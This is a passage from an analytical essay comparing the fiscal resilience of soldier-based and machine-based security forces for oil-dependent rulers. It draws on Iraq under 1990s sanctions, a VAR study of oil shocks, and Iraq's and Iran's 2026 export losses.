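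Running costs are harder to postpone. Crews can take spare parts from broken machines for a while, but eventually somebody has to buy new ones. The machines also need power, which even an oil state can't guarantee. By August 2021, five thermal power plants for which Venezuela had hired Chinese companies, at a cost of $4.9 billion, were producing no electricity, in one case because of a lack of fuel, according to leaked documents (Alianza Rebelde Investiga).

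B also needs far more foreign currency. In the example, only running costs and replacement are paid in dollars, and they come to $1.68 billion in a normal year for B and $0.4 billion for A. Without replacement, the figures are $0.67 billion and $0.16 billion, still more than a fourfold difference. A government can print local currency to cover the rest of A's budget, as Zaire's and South Sudan's did for their own spending, but it can't print dollars. If dollars run out, B can therefore stop before A does, even if B is cheaper in a slump.

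### Local factories and cheaper drones

A ruler who made his own machines could pay for them partly in local currency. Suppose half of B's running and replacement costs went to domestic workers and suppliers whose prices stayed the same in local currency. If the currency lost half its value, B with full replacement would cost $1.42 billion instead of $1.84 billion.

That saving comes from the factory workers, who take the pay cut that soldiers would have taken in Force A. They may strike, and the ruler depends on them as he does on his technicians. Local assembly also saves little if the chips, motors and batteries come from abroad.

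Few oil states can make much of this equipment themselves. Wezeman said in early 2015 that the Middle East's arms industry was growing but still small. Venezuela made drones in a factory at an air base, but Azpúrua and Puyosa report that Iranian personnel set it up. After Maduro's capture, the United States demanded that the new government break with Iran, so the factory gave Venezuela less independence than it seemed to.

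Falling machine prices would help a machine-heavy force whether or not it made anything locally. If every machine in the example cost half as much to buy, run and replace, the two forces would each cost $1.0 billion after the devaluation, with wages frozen and machines fully replaced. Soldiers would no longer be cheaper, and the ruler wouldn't have to let his fleet shrink.

A ruler can also save money by delaying drone purchases if prices fall steadily. If drones got 15 percent cheaper each year, the $3.4 billion that B needed to rebuild its fleet after four years would fall to less than $1.8 billion. Waiting could be a mistake against a foreign army, which would have been buying better drones in the meantime. Demonstrators are unlikely to rearm so quickly, but rebels might, since they could buy the cheaper drones too.

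### Buying on credit

Supplier credit changes the calculation most in the short run. The Chinese loan for Abuja's cameras covered 85 percent of the price, and credit covered the same share of the $36 million of military equipment that Angola agreed to buy from CATIC, a Chinese state arms company (Lusa's *Angola* (2025)). If B could buy its replacements on those terms, it would pay only $0.15 billion up front for $1.01 billion of machines. After the devaluation, with wages frozen, B would keep its whole fleet and cost $0.98 billion a year, compared with $1.0 billion for A.

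Credit can cover upkeep as well. In 2021 CATIC extended a technical assistance contract for Angola's air force, which Club of Mozambique lists as a $30.3 million Chinese loan. In April 2026 Angola's president approved €132.8 million in financing for 14 Italian helicopters, guaranteed by Italy's export credit agency. The agreement includes training, spare parts and technical help (Lusa (2026)).

Lenders of this kind would rather finance equipment than soldiers' pay, because their purpose is to help companies in their own countries make sales. A loan to pay soldiers in Luanda does nothing for a helicopter factory in Italy. A ruler in a slump may therefore find it easier to borrow for new equipment than for the payroll. That could explain how Angola added cameras while inflation was eroding its soldiers' pay, though no public record shows that the government ever had to choose between them.

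The debt is usually in foreign currency, and it falls due whatever the oil price. After four years of buying replacements this way, B would owe more than $3.4 billion before interest. By the end of 2020, Nigeria had paid China Eximbank $181 million in interest and principal, still owed $307 million, and had no working network. Tian and Lopes da Silva cite research on six Middle Eastern countries between 1988 and 2002 that links military spending to foreign debt. They also cite an estimate from such research that each 1 percent rise in military spending eventually adds 1.1 to 1.6 percent to external debt.

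A large customer can sometimes renegotiate its payments. In early 1994, with oil cheap and bills from the Kuwait war still coming in, Saudi Arabia got American arms makers to spread out its payments on about $9 billion of weapons. Their factories depended on Saudi orders, so they had good reason to wait. A small exporter that owes money for a few thousand cameras has much less to bargain with, and its supplier may be the only company that knows how to keep the cameras running.

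## What happens when exports stop altogether?

An export stoppage, usually caused by sanctions, a blockade or a war, prevents a ruler from shipping oil that he could still sell in a price crash, though for less money. Iraq has had its exports stopped twice, after 1990 and again in 2026, and Iran has faced an American blockade for much of 2026.

### Two weeks instead of seven months

In 2026 Iraq lost more than three-quarters of its oil exports in about two weeks, whereas the oil price took seven months to halve in 2014. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Iraq ships most of its oil. Iraqi exports dropped from about 3.5 million barrels a day in February to below 800,000 by March 15, according to Shafaq News' *Hormuz blockade threatens Iraq’s cash buffer* (2026). Production also fell by about two-thirds, because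 Iraq soon ran out of places to store the oil it couldn't ship.

A stoppage tends to raise the price for everyone who can still ship. 964media's *Iraq printed 25 trillion dinars as FM warns of salary risk* reports that Iraq exported nearly 100 million barrels in February and 18.6 million in March, while its revenue fell from $6.8 billion to about $1.95 billion. Revenue per barrel therefore rose from about $69 to about $105, so total revenue fell 71 percent while exports fell 81 percent. Iraq couldn't rely on the higher price for long. In May it offered discounts of more than $30 a barrel on some cargoes to persuade buyers to risk sending tankers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iraq salary delays amid Hormuz crisis*.

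When a ruler's oil exports stop, his oil-exporting neighbors can get richer, whereas a price crash makes them poorer along with him. When UN sanctions took Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil off the market in 1990, Saudi Arabia pumped enough extra oil to replace most of the loss and sold it at a higher price. It then helped to pay for the war against Iraq.

Reserves also run out faster. A government in roughly Iraq's position in early 2026 spends $9 billion a month, normally earns $7 billion from oil and has $90 billion in reserves. If the oil price halves, the monthly gap is $5.5 billion and the reserves last about 16 months. If exports stop, the gap is $9 billion and the reserves last ten months.

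Lenders are also more cautious when exports stop than when prices crash. After a crash they can expect the country to keep exporting, but in a stoppage nobody knows when exports will resume. Sanctions can ban lending and freeze the savings a government keeps abroad, as they did to Iraq in 1990.

### How Saddam Hussein kept his guards

On August 6, 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. Turkey and Saudi Arabia closed the pipelines that carried Iraqi oil across their territory, and Iraq's production fell from about 3 million barrels a day before the invasion to about 300,000 in 1991. Large-scale legal exports did not resume until December 1996, and even then the UN controlled the revenue and let Iraq spend it mainly on food, medicine and other civilian goods.

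Saddam Hussein still had some oil income of his own. Jordan kept buying Iraqi oil, truck drivers smuggled more into Turkey, and in later years Iraq took kickbacks from companies that traded under the UN program. American weapons inspectors estimated his illegal income at about $10.9 billion between 1990 and 2003, or less than $1 billion a year.

Saddam Hussein's most dangerous moment came in March 1991, just after American-led forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Rebels in the mostly Shia south and the Kurdish north took over most of the country's provinces, and many regular soldiers joined them or went home. The Republican Guard, an elite force recruited largely from Sunni Arabs, stayed loyal and used tanks and helicopters to recapture the southern cities within weeks.

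Saddam then had to keep this force loyal for another twelve years on very little money. Ordinary wages wouldn't have been enough, because the government printed dinars to pay its bills and their street value fell from about 4 to the dollar before the invasion to about 3,000 by the end of 1995. A teacher's monthly salary came to be worth a few dollars. The Republican Guard had higher pay, and it also received goods that inflation couldn't devalue, such as cars, land and better food.

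The rest of the population got monthly food rations starting in September 1990, so most Iraqis came to depend on the state for food just as it lost most of its income.

Officers also had reasons to fear Saddam's fall. Many came from his home region around Tikrit or from allied tribes, and they had seen rebels kill officials of the ruling Baath party in 1991. Several security services watched the army and one another. In the coup calculation used earlier, all of this raises C, what officers lose if a coup fails, so a ruler who has lost his rent can partly replace payments with fear. With q at 0.4 and V at 100, raising C from 50 to 67 cuts the payment needed for loyalty from 10 to about zero.

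These methods worked better on the core than on everyone else. In 1994 the government decreed that deserters should have an ear cut off, a sign of how many conscripts were leaving. Even Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam who had run the weapons industry, fled to Jordan in August 1995. But the core as a whole stayed loyal, and the regime ended only when an American-led force invaded in 2003.

Iraq's machines did worse than its loyal soldiers. The embargo covered weapons and spare parts, which printed dinars couldn't buy, and Iraq's air force did not fly at all during the 2003 invasion. A ruler with an imported robot army would have had the same trouble finding parts. Advocates of automation can point to March 1991, when a loyal minority with heavy weapons defeated a rebellion across much of the country, but that force still needed thousands of people willing to fire on Iraqi cities.

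### A simulated boycott

Iraq is only one country, and the war did much of the damage there. Dizaji (2019) looked for a general pattern in 14 Middle Eastern rentier states between 1990 and 2017 in *The potential impact of oil sanctions on military spending and democracy*, a working paper from Erasmus University's Institute of Social Studies.

The paper uses a panel vector autoregression, a model in which several variables can all affect one another over time. There are five of them: oil rents, government revenue, military spending and other government spending, all as shares of GDP, and the Polity score for democracy. In its simplest form the model is

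this year's values = A × last year's values + a constant for each country + this year's shocks

where A is a table of numbers that the data determine. Dizaji then feeds in a sudden drop in oil rents of one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing, and follows the other variables for ten years. He assumes that oil rents can affect everything else within the same year, while the democracy score can affect nothing else until the next.

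In the simulation, government revenue falls at once. Military spending as a share of GDP rises for two or three years, then falls, and is lowest ten years after the shock. The democracy score rises throughout.

The military's share of GDP can rise early on even when military spending falls, if GDP falls faster. If GDP falls from 100 to 80 and military spending from 5 to 4.5, the share rises from 5 to 5.6 percent. Dizaji gives much the same explanation, that governments are slow to cut spending and run deficits instead. SIPRI found a similar delay after the 2014 crash.

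The paper is weaker evidence about boycotts than its title suggests, because the boycott is hypothetical. The model is estimated from every rise and fall in oil rents, including those caused by the world price, and treats a boycott as another such fall. It therefore leaves out the features that make a stoppage different, such as frozen savings and richer neighbors.

Dizaji also uses a lenient standard for significance, counting a result as significant if a 68 percent confidence band excludes zero. Most researchers use a 95 percent band, which is about twice as wide. One extreme value could also strongly affect the results. Military spending averages 5.5 percent of GDP in the data but reaches 117 percent in one case, almost certainly Kuwait in 1991, after the Iraqi occupation had wrecked its economy. By a rough calculation from the averages in the paper, that one observation accounts for about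 half of the variation in military spending.

The finding on democracy is hard to reconcile with Iraq, where more than twelve years of real sanctions brought no political opening. The slow fall in military spending is more plausible. Dizaji and Mohammad Reza Farzanegan had earlier found that, from 1960 to 2017, sanctions by the United States alone had no significant effect on Iran's military spending, but that spending fell when other countries joined in. Farzanegan had also found that Iran's military and security spending responded to oil shocks while its social spending did not, the opposite of what a ruler who always put his soldiers first would do.

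### Iraq in 2026: late pay and a quick recovery

By May 2026, Iraq was exporting fewer than 9 million barrels of oil a month, down from 99 million in February, and its monthly oil revenue had fallen from $6.8 billion to about $900 million. These figures come from *Buying time*, an analysis published by the American University of Iraq in Sulaimani. A pipeline to Turkey still carried 4 to 7 million barrels a month, but the government needed about $9 billion a month for running expenses.

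Iraq covered the gap by borrowing at home, delaying building projects and leaving bills unpaid. The foreign minister explains in The National's *Iraq warns of fiscal disaster if Iran war persists* (2026) that the country was using its reserves to back domestic bonds. 964media reported that the state had also printed money, which the central bank denied.

By summer this was no longer enough to pay everyone on time. Mahmoud (2026), in *Iraq struggles with July salary payments as oil revenue fails*, reports that in early August many public employees had not yet received their July pay, and that officials were considering paying salaries every 45 days, though the government later denied this. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iraq’s Government Admits Difficulty Paying Salaries on Time* quotes the health minister as saying "There is no money." The delays reached two weeks, according to Channel8's *Iraq’s First-Half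 Budget Deficit Reaches 22 Trillion Dinars*. Public employees in the Kurdistan Region usually wait longest, and the money for their July salaries arrived on August 17, according to Peregraf's *KRG Receives 830.8 Billion Dinars in Federal Funding for July Salaries* (2026).

It is unclear whether soldiers and police were among those who waited. The finance minister said that he had paid "several ministries" 3 trillion of the 7.8 trillion dinars he needed, and that pensioners would come next. Jangadost, in *Iraqi Finance Ministry Faces 3.3 Trillion Dinar Salary Deficit*, doesn't name the ministries. Schaer and Adnan (2026), in *Iran war leaves Iraq running out of money*, describe small protests involving university staff and electricity workers. A government short of cash would have good reason to pay armed men first, but that is a guess.

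The evidence is better for one security force, though it dates only from the autumn. The Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF) are mostly Shia militias on the Iraqi state payroll, though some of the militias also have members who are not on it. For *Iran’s Financial Woes Hit Iraqi Militia Paychecks*, Hussein (2026) interviewed fighters from three Iran-aligned militias and their relatives. In early November, the minority of fighters registered with the PMF were still being paid, but the others had received nothing for at least two months.

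The government protected pay at the expense of nearly everything else. Total spending in May was about a quarter lower than a year earlier, and Schaer and Adnan cite consultants who found that salaries, pensions and social security took up 99 percent of what remained for running the state. The upkeep of a fleet of police robots would have had to come out of the last 1 percent, along with everything else, unless the government protected it as it did wages.

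Exports then recovered to about 42 million barrels in July and 2.65 million barrels a day in September. In October they were back to their prewar level of about 3.5 million a day, according to Al-Monitor's *Iraq has reached understandings with US to allow oil exports through Hormuz* (2026). By then the foreign minister put Iraq's losses from the war at $60 billion.

Even normal exports may not cover Iraq's spending. The IMF estimated in 2025 that Iraq needs to sell 3.5 million barrels of oil a day at more than $84 each to meet its regular expenses without heavy borrowing. That year Iraq spent $13 billion more than it collected, even though the Strait of Hormuz was open throughout.

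This case can show whether a state is able to keep paying salaries, but not whether an autocrat survives, because Iraq's government is elected. KAS, a German political foundation, reports that parliament approved most of the new cabinet in May, in the middle of the crisis. The worst of the stoppage also ended well before the government would have run out of money. In August the government said that its reserves and other income could cover salaries for another 10 or 11 months.

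### Iran in 2026: are the Guards unpaid?

Iran closed the strait to others and then lost its own exports to an American naval blockade of its southern ports, which the United States lifted and later reimposed. In October Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said the blockade had kept at least $25 billion of Iranian crude off the market. He also said the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects the regime, was not paying its troops.

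Central Command is fighting Iran and enforcing the blockade, so it has an interest in showing that the blockade works. The claim was also not new. According to AFSI's *Is Iran Hanging on by a Thread?*, President Trump had written in the spring that Iran's military and police were complaining about missed pay.

Independent reporting confirms that Iran is short of money, but not that the Guards are unpaid. *Iran is running out of money and can't even pay its troops* (Ma, 2026) repeats Cooper's claim and cites the New York Times on protests by retired government employees who had not received their full pensions. Iranian officials admitted to financial difficulties but denied that they could no longer support their allies, according to an Al Jazeera report reprinted in *Iran denies collapse is close as US claims IRGC running out* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026). The central bank governor dismissed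 talk of collapse in *Iran's cenbank chief rejects claims of economic collapse as 'illusion'* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet PressTV.

Cooper's claim that some allied militias were withholding pay to send money to the Guards has more support. Hussein's five sources in Iraq, who spoke to a US-funded outlet, describe the missed pay. Michael Knights, an analyst, told Al Jazeera that Iraqi militias were sending money abroad to help Iran while some of their own men got paid late. The researcher Sarah Lerch Zilberberg disagrees with Cooper about the Guards themselves. In an interview reported by The Yeshiva World's *REGIME IN PANIC* (2026), she said that Tehran was still financing its security forces.

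Iran seems unlikely to stop paying the Guards altogether. They number up to 200,000, according to the German broadcaster DW. If each earned the equivalent of $300 a month, the yearly wage bill would be $720 million, less than 3 percent of the $25 billion. Iran pays them in rials, which it can print. The Guards also have their own businesses. One researcher told DW that military and religious foundations control well over half of Iran's economic output. Oil normally provides only about a third of the state budget, compared with about 90 percent in Iraq.

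A government can still fail to pay its forces for practical reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that on March 11 the United States and Israel hit a data center of Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of the army and the Guards. Banks were running out of banknotes even before the war.

Inflation is the more certain problem. Consumer prices in July were 87.9 percent higher than a year earlier, according to official Iranian figures in Axios' *5 ways Iran's economy is wilting under Trump's pressure* (2026). A guardsman on a fixed wage would have lost 47 percent of his purchasing power even if he was always paid on time.

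Whatever happened to their pay, the Guards kept fighting. In the autumn Iran stepped up its attacks on shipping while its security forces fought separatists in the southeast, and in early December the Islamic Republic was still in power. If Cooper is right, an ideological force at war can go without pay for some time; otherwise, the blockade has not yet tested the Guards' loyalty in this way. A harder test may come soon, because Ma reports that payments for the last oil Iran shipped, mostly to China, could run out in December.

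### Cameras, shutdowns and drones

Iran built up automated surveillance well before the blockade. In April 2023 police began using cameras to identify women without headscarves and sent them warnings by text message, which required few officers. But police still had to impound the cars of women who ignored the warnings, and in July 2023 the government sent its morality patrols back onto the streets. UN investigators reported in 2025 that Iran was also flying drones over public places to look for uncovered women. Cameras and drones made enforcement cheaper and more widespread, but people still did the work that required force.

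The government used its control of the internet in a similar way. During nationwide protests in January 2026, it cut the country off, which made it harder for protesters to organize and to show the outside world what was happening. A few engineers can do that with almost no imported parts. But the government still relied on people to do the shooting, and they killed thousands.

There is little public information about how these systems worked in the months when the blockade was squeezing pay. Gulf News' *Who's in charge* refers to another internet blackout in the spring. *Iran Update, August 28, 2026* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, describes the authorities pursuing networks that had allegedly helped drive the winter protests. The authorities may well have used cameras and phone records to find members of these networks, but nothing suggests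 that machines detained them.

Drones are the only machines whose supply clearly held up. ISW's *Iran Update Special Report, August 18, 2026* (2026) cites an NBC News report, based on a European government document, that Russia was still sending Iran drone components across the Caspian Sea in July. The American navy can't reach the Caspian, and Russia has its own reasons to help Iran fight the United States. A ruler with such an ally might keep his machines supplied even while he struggled to pay his soldiers. But Iran has used Russian-improved drones against American forces, and Russia might be less willing to supply equipment for policing Tehran.
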